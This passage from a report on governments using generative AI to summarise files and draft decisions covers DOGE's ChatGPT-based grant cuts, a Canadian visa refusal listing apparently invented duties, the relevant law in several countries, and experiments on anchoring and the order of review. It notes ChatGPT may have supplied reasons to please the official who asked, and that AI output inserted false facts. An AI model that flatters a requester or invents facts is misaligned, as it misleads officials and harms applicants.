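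The Albany explanation shows what goes wrong when nobody states the rule. Its factual claim is correct, since the project would have restored the house. But whether preserving Dutch architecture counts as DEI depends on a definition that nobody had supplied, so a careful reader couldn't have shown that the answer was right or wrong. The wording of the question added to the problem, because almost anything can "relate at all" to a broad subject. McMahon thought ChatGPT might also have picked up that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, but the ruling doesn't describe a test of it. A first step would be to run the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition.

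McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected to some of the explanations without knowing that they came from ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation to keep funding certain grants. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name, which McMahon called a "fig leaf"; DOGE's own staff had added his typed signature.

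ChatGPT's effect on the outcome is less clear. Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants on the basis of its output. But McMahon found that DOGE had terminated 1,057 grants solely because it considered them related to DEI, and the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings from NEH staff. DOGE also spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, most of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh". Because DOGE kept so few grants, it might have cancelled many of the others whatever ChatGPT had answered. In that case, ChatGPT's explanations served more to justify the decision than to inform it.

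The termination notices didn't contain those explanations. One version stated that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the agreement. This is a factual claim about each recipient, but McMahon found that DOGE had made no such individual findings. According to the ruling, DOGE's staff drafted the notices, so people can produce unverified and unfaithful reasons in bulk without a model.

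The government argued that ChatGPT had merely helped to bring out the context of the grants. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the government could not blame ChatGPT. She ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Better explanations would not have made the terminations lawful, because she objected to the criterion itself, even where ChatGPT had applied it coherently. The ruling doesn't prohibit all use of models to draft reasons. Ascher, who is highly critical of DOGE, thinks that models could help agencies set out competing views or find weaknesses in a draft, if accountable officials can check the work.

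McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay out the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A higher court could still overturn her legal conclusions. The account of how Fox used ChatGPT is more certain, because it rests largely on his own testimony and DOGE's spreadsheets.

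### The immunologist who supposedly wired control panels

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence in Canada while working at McMaster University. The immigration department refused her in February 2026, saying her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. The letter listed duties that were not hers, including "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

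In a disclaimer, the letter also acknowledged that the department had used generative AI to help process the application, but stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Star believes this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal.

The case is strong evidence that the department's check failed. The refusal depended on a claim about what Dr Adé did at work, which is the easiest kind to verify. An officer who compared the duties in the letter with those in her application could hardly have missed that hers were an immunologist's and the letter's were something like an electrician's. The officer either skipped the comparison or made it carelessly, and Dr Adé could not judge the quality of the check from the statement that an officer had verified the content.

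The evidence that AI invented the duties is weaker. Her lawyer believes it "hallucinated" them, and the disclaimer makes this plausible. But the duties read like those of a real job, so they could also have come from another applicant's file, through a software fault or an officer's mistake. Her lawyer said he would love to see what the officer saw. The department could settle the question by releasing the generated text and the documents it came from.

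Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the department told a reporter officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. This seems to contradict the disclaimer, unless the department doesn't count summarising a file or drafting a letter as part of deciding. An official can make that distinction in good faith, but it offers little protection if the generated text supplies a fact the refusal depends on, because the officer then decides based on a job the applicant never had.

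Technologies other than AI also shape these letters. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes how the department's officers have used a tool called Chinook to organise files and prepare reasons for large numbers of visa and permit applications. A rule that officials must compare every stated fact with the file would apply to text from any source, so nobody would first have to work out whether a tool counts as AI.

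### Horvath and the quotation from no ruling

The next case probably doesn't involve an AI error, although it looks like a typical one. In 2024, a division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board took away a man's refugee status because of a conviction in Hungary for harassing his former partner. He said he hadn't known about the charge and that the police force he used to work for had made it up. A central question was whether harassment counted as a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. To answer it, the board member quoted the Federal Court as saying, "Canadian Courts have consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime."

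The Federal Court had never said this in any ruling. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that in *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Judge Angus Grant called the source a "phantom" decision, found several other errors and sent the case back. Grant objected because the board had cited a nonexistent authority on the question that decided the case. He would have excused a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law.

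Nobody has shown that AI was involved. The subject didn't come up in court, and the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe the board used it. He thinks the board member was careless and misunderstood the large amount of case law the government had submitted. The board says it directs its members not to use AI in adjudicative work, including writing decisions. Someone could have ignored that instruction, but without evidence of that, *Horvath* is better understood as a reminder that people also produce unverified reasoning. A ban on AI would not have prevented the mistake if Ivanyi is right, but searching for the quotation might have.

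To check a legal citation, the official has to find the ruling in the court's own records, confirm that it contains the quoted words, read enough of it to see whether it supports the point, and make sure that no later ruling has overturned it. A source link into the case file isn't enough, because the file itself may be wrong. Canadian officials have found nonexistent court rulings cited in applicants' submissions, according to Western Standard's *Canada’s immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*. Even an accurate AI summary of such a submission could carry the false ruling into the draft reasons, with a working link to the page where the applicant cited it.

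This will matter more if the board goes ahead with its plans. Western Standard reports that the board is exploring AI for drafting summaries and preparing case files, and developing tools to help members write clearer, shorter rulings, while people continue to make the final decisions.

### Would it help to see the opposite argument?

If a model can argue for either outcome, an agency could ask it for both arguments. The official would then see the best case for paying Ms Lind beside the draft refusal. A good case would almost certainly use the email on page 41, so it could reveal what the refusal had left out.

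Recchia and colleagues tested this idea with 192 people recruited online. Participants answered four difficult questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked the four questions directly beforehand, it had answered three correctly. Half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each possible answer, before they started their conversation.

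Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

The arguments made people more cautious. On average, participants who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's original answer, while the others multiplied those odds by about five. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who read both arguments were significantly more likely to answer correctly.

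This is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to catch faulty drafts, but the researchers had not planned the analysis behind it. A planned test found no significant effect of the arguments on people's ability to move towards right answers rather than wrong ones. The arguments may simply have made people more sceptical of everything the model wrote. That should lead them to reject some of the model's correct answers, yet their overall score was no lower than the other group's. Their confidence matched their accuracy less well, however, so an official who has read both sides may be a poorer judge of when to ask a colleague.

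Recchia and colleagues also found that participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. In 20 of these conversations, the model supported the right answer this time, and in 12 the participant got there by accident, from prior knowledge or by some other route that had little to do with questioning the model. In the other 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. By this count, they caught about one in five wrong answers through their own questioning, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

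Unlike these participants, an official has the file and should know the law. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from people who already had knowledge the model lacked. An official who has read page 41 can reject the draft's false claim at once, whereas one who knows only the draft has to find a contradiction in what the model wrote.

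Looking things up does not fully solve the problem either. In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online, some with guidance from the same model. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found mainly what supported the answer they started from, like an official who goes back to the file only to confirm the summary.

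The opposite argument adds another set of claims to check, and the model may invent facts or rules that make a weak case look plausible. Where the outcome is obvious, two equally fluent arguments could make it seem uncertain. It would make sense to try the method first on refusals where the parties dispute the facts, and to count how many faulty drafts officials catch with and without it.

### Drafting after the decision

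An agency could also avoid much of the problem by giving the model a smaller task. If Ms Lind's official first reads the file, decides, and notes her grounds with page numbers, the model only has to turn her notes into a clear letter, and there is a human record behind the reasons it gives. The official still has to check the letter, since a model can add a rule about senior management that her notes never mentioned, but she can compare it with her half page of notes before she goes back to the 64 pages.

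A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, offers some support for this division of work. Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating things such as texts. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the overall disadvantage of combining the two disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so current models may give different results. A statement of reasons also belongs to both categories, because it is a text that explains a decision.

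This arrangement saves less time than a complete draft because the official does all the reading and deciding herself, but in complex cases editing used up the time that complete drafts saved the Colorado officials. An agency that tries both methods should count the errors left in the signed letters as well as the time taken. Counting edits is a poor substitute for counting errors, since Ms Lind's official did edit the draft but changed only one word.

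## Working out which legal duties apply

An official who decides first and then has a model turn her notes into a letter has clearly made the decision herself. If she signs a refusal that a model drafted before she opened the file, it is less clear who decided, and several legal duties depend on the answer. An agency's lawyer would first ask who made the decision, then whether the law treats it as automated and whether it treats the tool as high-risk. A tool can raise a serious legal problem on one of these questions and none on another. The rules also differ between countries, so it helps to consider Ms Lind's case under several countries' laws.

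### Who decided?

When a statute gives an authority a decision to make, the authority has to make it itself. English courts have accepted since the *Carltona* ruling of 1943 that officials can decide in a minister's name, but a minister can't hand the decision to an outsider unless the law allows it. An authority also can't fetter its discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that nothing about the applicant could change the result.

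Signing a decision doesn't prove that the official made it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. He issued the refusal himself, but the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An office that expects its officials to sign whatever the model drafts would be in a similar position.

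Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches the UK rule against fettering when the algorithm is the agency's own, and the rule against improper delegation when it is an outside developer's. They found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of the six other countries they examined.

Signing a letter carelessly can also harm the person it favours. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a template to produce a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. The third judge thought that the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with technology. On the majority's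 view, an agency that sent Ms Lind a grant that no official had read might later argue that it had never decided to pay her.

### Facts the official never saw

An official must also consider everything the law makes relevant. The best precedent for AI summaries is a case about a human-written one, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). An Australian minister had to decide whether to grant land to its traditional owners. A mining company had told earlier ministers that the land included most of a uranium deposit it had found. The department's brief to the new minister left this out, and he approved the grant. The High Court held that he had failed to consider something he was bound to consider. He was entitled to rely on a summary, but he bore the risk that it omitted a material fact.

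In 2005 the English Court of Appeal held that a minister doesn't automatically know whatever the officials know. That reasoning would also make it hard for an agency to claim that it had considered page 41 because the model had processed it. An omission can make a decision unlawful only if the omitted material matters. A summary can leave out Ms Lind's January rota, but her email bears directly on whether she tried to keep her job.

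American law also lets decision-makers have help reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the person who decides must consider the evidence, but it allowed competent subordinates to sift and analyse that evidence first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court largely barred lawyers from questioning officials about how they had reached a decision. As a result, applicants will often struggle to enforce the duty to consider the evidence.

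A false statement of fact can be a separate ground of challenge. The English test, from a 2004 asylum case, requires a mistake about an existing fact, where the true position is uncontentious and verifiable, the applicant wasn't to blame, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. "She did not ask for them" would meet this test, since the email proves she asked. "Day shifts were available" might not, because the employer and the supervisor contradict each other and a court would leave that dispute to the agency.

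### Reasons that someone else wrote

English law has no general duty to give reasons. The duty usually comes from the statute for the particular benefit or permit. Where it exists, the reasons must be intelligible and address the main points in dispute. The draft refusal would fail this test because it does not address the doctor's advice, and the same would be true if the official had written all of it.

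Adopting another person's words isn't unlawful in itself. In *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a Canadian trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved, but held that copying alone didn't make the judgment invalid. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge hadn't put his mind to the issues. By that standard, an official may sign a good draft unchanged. Errors, such as the control panels in Dr Adé's refusal, are both faults in the reasons and evidence that nobody thought about them.

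An agency may not be able to correct the reasons in its decision letter later. English courts let an authority clarify its reasons during litigation but are reluctant to let it substitute new ones. If the official refused Ms Lind because the official disbelieved the doctor's letter, but signed a draft about day shifts, the agency may have to defend a ground the official never relied on.

Letters drafted after the decision are much safer. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines for judges, which Mondaq summarises, make a similar distinction. Judges may not delegate decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program, but they may delegate proofreading and dictation. The guidelines are advisory and apply to courts, but the distinction seems to apply equally to a benefits office.

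### Is the decision automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law, because claimants have no contract with the agency and are hardly free to refuse consent.

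A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made it riskier for agencies to assume, as they tend to, that "solely" exempts them if they have a human in the loop. The case (C-634/21) concerned a lender that refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. They also saw a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to.

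The ruling fits some AI tools better than others. A risk score that decides whether an agency stops someone's benefit is close to SCHUFA's product, even if the agency calculates it in-house. The Polish profiles, which officials rejected in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, would be another obvious candidate. A draft refusal proposes an outcome, so a court could treat it the same way. It would be much harder to justify extending the ruling to a case summary, which doesn't propose an outcome.

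A high acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence that an agency draws strongly on its drafts, in court as in a pilot. If officials refuse 97 of every 100 people for whom the model drafts a refusal, that looks like SCHUFA's "almost all cases", but the drafts may have been correct. The agency would be in a far stronger position if it could also show that its officials catch wrong drafts.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act made it easier to automate significant decisions, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene, but it kept tighter limits for sensitive data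 such as health, religion and political opinions. Ms Lind's file contains a doctor's letter, and asylum interviews are full of such data, so agencies most need their human involvement to be meaningful in these cases.

The Act doesn't say what "meaningful" requires, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) put its guidance on AI under review when the Act passed. Under that guidance, a token check isn't enough. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system, weigh and interpret its recommendation, and consider all the available information and other relevant factors. Ms Lind's official had the authority but didn't weigh the recommendation, and changing one word of the draft would be a weak defence.

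An official who reads only the summary, but thinks hard about it and writes her own refusal, is probably involved meaningfully enough to keep the decision outside the rules on automation. The decision is still open to challenge because she never considered page 41.

### Is the tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act regulates tools according to their intended use, and Annex III lists the uses it treats as high-risk. Two of them cover most of the casework discussed so far. For benefits, the list covers systems that authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility" of people for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. For asylum, visas and residence permits, it covers systems that "assist" authorities in examining applications, including assessing how reliable the evidence is. An asylum summary is therefore on the list almost by definition, but a benefits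 agency can argue that its summary doesn't evaluate anyone. Arts grants and most business licences aren't on the list.

Article 6(3) exempts listed tools that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the law firm Freshfields, providers can themselves declare that a system is exempt if it meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt, which excludes most risk scores.

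One argument for treating a case summary as a preparatory task is that the Act's preamble gives file-handling tools as examples, including indexing, searching, text processing and translation. Another is that the summary recommends nothing, the official still has the whole file, and the assessment comes afterwards.

The opposing argument is that the preamble accepts these tasks because their possible effect on the later assessment is very low. Translating a file keeps all its facts, but summarising it means choosing which ones the official reads first. If two accurate summaries of the same file can lead to refusal rates of 50% and 38%, as in the earlier illustration, it is hard to argue that a summary doesn't materially influence the outcome.

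The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, strengthen the second reading. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Cuatrecasas reports that the exemptions don't cover a system that is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Gowling WLG adds that splitting a product into modules doesn't make it exempt, and that a provider claiming an exemption has to document it. An agency that buys one product to summarise files and draft refusals should therefore expect the whole product to count as high-risk.

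Whether the exemption covers a standalone summary remains arguable. The second reading seems better for any free-text summary that officials see before the file, and the first for a tool that only lists page numbers by topic. An agency that wants to rely on the exemption could compare two groups of officials to test whether the summaries change their decisions, and it should drop the claim if they do. The guidelines aren't law and aren't yet final. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

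If the tool is high-risk, its provider has to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

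Making officials aware of the risk of bias does little to prevent it. Most of the junior lawyers who threw the dice said the number was irrelevant, but it still influenced them. A provider could add an on-screen warning and claim to have met this part of Article 14 without helping officials spot errors. The article also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output, which is more useful, at least in offices that give them time to do so.

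None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave these dates while the change was still a proposal. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The GDPR and the ordinary duties of administrative law apply now.

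### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so an agency can't avoid the directive by having an official sign the decision. Mondaq reports that the June 2025 version applies to nearly all federal bodies when they use a system to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". A risk score is clearly such an assessment. A summary that only repeats what Ms Lind said may not be, but one that describes her as having left by choice comes close.

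The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. Agencies must also notify people, explain decisions and document them. The directive is government policy, so a breach doesn't by itself make a decision unlawful, but a court could treat it as a sign that the decision was unreasonable. The immigration department seems to have treated drafting a letter as separate from deciding an application, but the words "related assessment" make that distinction harder to defend.

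The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person oversees that decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these practices.

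"Principal basis" is a higher threshold than Canada's "assists". A draft that officials nearly always sign should meet it, but an agency will say that it bases its decisions on the file, not the summary. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Colorado's questionnaire tool, because state offices decide unemployment claims. Constitutional due process does bind the states. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not cut off welfare payments without a hearing before an impartial person who states the reasons and evidence for the decision.

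### The legal opinion on the UK asylum tools

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) applies the UK duties to the Home Office's summarisation and policy search tools. The group, which campaigns against the tools, commissioned this legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They signed it in February, two months before the summarisation tool went live, and the group published it in March. The opinion is not legally binding, so its weight depends on its arguments.

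The barristers are less concerned about delegation than Zerilli and colleagues. From what they knew of the tools, officials didn't appear to be handing over their decisions or fettering their discretion, though they note that this could change with how officials use the tools in practice. They also write that no issue would arise over relevant considerations if the official properly considered all the source material, but they see a danger if the official relies on the summary instead.

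Their most demanding argument is that asylum claims call for a heightened version of the duty to make reasonable inquiries, known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. In their view, the Home Office must measure how often the tools are wrong, assess their effect on the quality of decisions, test for bias, consider alternatives and keep monitoring the results after rollout. The pilots did some of this but were too small to rule out substantial harm. A court might still accept them, because judges normally ask only whether an authority's inquiries were reasonable.

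The barristers also argue that applicants have a right to know about the tools and to see the summaries, and they call the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". On most other points they write of risks, and *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, from Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street, uses the phrase "significant risk". The Open Rights Group later summarised the opinion as finding that the department's failure to follow the government's AI Playbook and meet its other obligations was likely to be unlawful. This overstates the opinion on the Playbook, because the barristers thought it unlikely that departments have a direct legal duty to follow it as a whole.

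Norris, answering for the government, told Parliament that the summarisation tool is only an aid and that officials have to read all the evidence. If they do, that resolves the barristers' main worry about relevant considerations. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials don't have to verify the AI output against the source. Both statements can be true, because an official can read the whole transcript as instructed without comparing it with the summary that shaped how she read it. The government's answer also doesn't address the duty of inquiry. After specialists failed 45 of 203 summaries, a judge would want to know what the department did next.

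The analysis may soon need updating. In November 2025, Norris told Parliament that the department was also developing a letter-writing assistant for caseworkers. This should raise few new problems if it only drafts the wording of a decision that the official has already taken, but if it proposes the reasons first, it will be much harder to tell who decided than it is with a summary.

The table gives the most likely legal position for each type of tool in benefits and asylum work. Several entries are predictions about questions that courts and regulators have not yet settled.

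| Tool | What the official has to do | Automated-decision rules (EU and UK) | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Canadian directive | US federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index or search that only points to pages | Consider all relevant evidence | Unlikely to apply | Probably exempt as preparatory | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| Case summary | Find and consider relevant facts it omits | Unlikely to apply | Disputed, but probably high-risk if officials read it first | May apply | Applies only if it is a principal basis for the decision |
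| Flag or risk score | Look at the person's own circumstances | Apply if the outcome largely follows the score | High-risk if it evaluates eligibility, with no exemption for profiling | Applies | Applies if it is a principal basis for the decision |
| Draft reasons with a proposed outcome | Reach her own decision and sign only reasons she holds | Apply if her review is a token one | High-risk | Very likely applies | Probably applies if officials usually sign |
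| Letter written from the official's notes | Check that it matches her notes | Don't apply | Probably exempt | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |

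## Arranging the official's review

A legal duty to consider the whole file doesn't tell Ms Lind's official what to open first. Her agency could arrange the work in four ways:

- **AI output first.** She reads the summary and the draft refusal, then turns to the file.
- **File first.** She reads the 64 pages and writes down a provisional view, and only then does the system show her the output.
- **On request.** She works from the file, and the output stays hidden unless she asks for it.
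- **Challenge only.** She decides and drafts the letter herself, then has the model look for faults in it.

The experiments that compare these orders of review used online workers, radiologists and other doctors, not officials deciding claims, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect in a benefits office than to its size.

### AI output first

The closest test of a summary comes from online shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four Amazon products. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of the customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had reworded real summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

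According to the study's regression estimates, people who read the summary before the reviews moved about 0.9 points towards it, while those who read it afterwards moved about 0.4. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Negative summaries moved opinions much more than positive ones. When read first, a negative summary moved opinions by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3, although people who had just read a seller's description may just have had more room to lower their opinions than to raise them.

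Most research on anchoring uses numbers, so this experiment is useful evidence that prose can anchor people too. It also suggests that a draft refusal may sway officials more than a draft grant. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. When the two conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews, so reading the source afterwards helps. But they had only four short reviews to read and could not skip them.

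### File first

The idea of making people think before they see advice predates today's chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of three other designs, one made people answer first, one made them click to see the suggestion, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it.

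When the AI was wrong, people chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the three slower ones. The slower designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. None of them removed the harm from the AI's mistakes. On the questions the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without any AI, 27% with the slower designs and 8% with the immediate ones.

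Across all questions, the slower designs scored 57% and the immediate ones 56%. Since the slower designs did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. Working backwards from the averages, people were right about 67% of the time when a correct suggestion came late and 72% when it came immediately. The slower designs therefore gained 19 points on each wrong suggestion and lost about 5 on each correct one. The two cancel out at an error rate of

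5 / (5 + 19) = 21%

With a tool that is right 95% of the time, slowing people down would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. If the agency considers causing an error three times as bad as failing to prevent one, the break-even error rate falls to about 8%. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but it shows why an agency needs to know its tool's error rate before it chooses the order of steps in the review.

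In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order matters with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. The AI-first group accepted 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, and the other group accepted 65%. On findings with relatively clear answers, the AI-first group was right less often when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%) and slightly more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which surprised the researchers.

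These effects are small, and they come from a small study. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with lay participants, one of which found a marginal gain from answering first, while the other found no difference. Among the radiologists, the order made little difference to findings that needed urgent treatment, possibly because they took more care over these.

The radiologists who made their own assessment before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of 10,560 entries, although the AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%. An official who has already written down a decision to refuse may be just as reluctant to revise it.

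Doctors in a 2026 trial were more flexible. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 43 who diagnosed first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The 27 who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the doctors who diagnosed first saw the model's analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They took about a minute longer per case than the AI-first group. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to a significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

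One possible reason for the difference is that the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, while the physicians saw a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that doctors who diagnosed first converged strongly on the AI's answer afterwards. That group had only five doctors, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that writing down a first view stops people from being swayed by the AI.

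For casework, the best argument for reading the file before the AI summary is that an official who has read the file can notice when the summary leaves something out, such as an email on page 41. These experiments didn't test this, because the radiologists had the whole X-ray in front of them whichever order they worked in.

For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with 51 social service practitioners in a Southeast Asian country, 24 of whom tried a GPT-4 tool on anonymised files from their own recent cases. When the tool left the risk of violence out of its account of a family conflict, one of them asked, "Where is the violence?" The same worker was content to copy and paste the tool's reports and amend them where necessary. This worker noticed the omission because they knew the case, but a colleague who took over the file with only the report might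 have missed it.

### Output on request, or only as a challenge

If officials see AI output only on request, those who don't ask avoid anchoring but lose the benefit of correct output. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. Officials might likewise ask less often in their most serious cases, and an official who has overlooked the email has no particular reason to ask about it. The time this takes depends on how often officials ask.

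The same research found that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. In casework, "I don't know" is often the right answer. For example, the official handling Ms Lind's case should probably ring the employer about the day shifts before deciding. The decision screen should therefore offer "more evidence needed" as prominently as "grant" and "refuse".

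If the model only challenges a draft the official has already finished, it can't influence her first decision. This order adds time because she does all the usual work before the model starts, and correct criticism helps only if she is willing to revise. In a similar arrangement, the physicians who diagnosed first improved on average after the model criticised their answers.

But the official's draft can also sway the model. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for whether the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. It contained all three in 48% of cases where the physician had gone first, but in only 3% where the model had gone first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) likewise reports that a clinician's reasoning can change a model's later output for better or worse. If the official pastes in her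 refusal and the model finds nothing wrong, its answer may only reflect her draft. The model should list the evidence for each outcome from the file alone before it receives her draft.

| Order | Pull of wrong output | Use of correct output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output first | Strongest | Usually best | Least, if officials skip part of the file |
| File first | Probably weaker | Sometimes worse, because people stick to their first view | About the same for an X-ray, possibly much more for a long file |
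| On request | None unless the official asks | None unless the official asks | Depends on the number of requests |
| Challenge only | Weak on the first decision | Depends on willingness to revise | Added to the normal work |

### Source links and confidence marks

The agency can also change what appears on the screen, whatever the order of review. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 online participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. When the answers came with source links, participants opened at least one in only 22–28% of cases.

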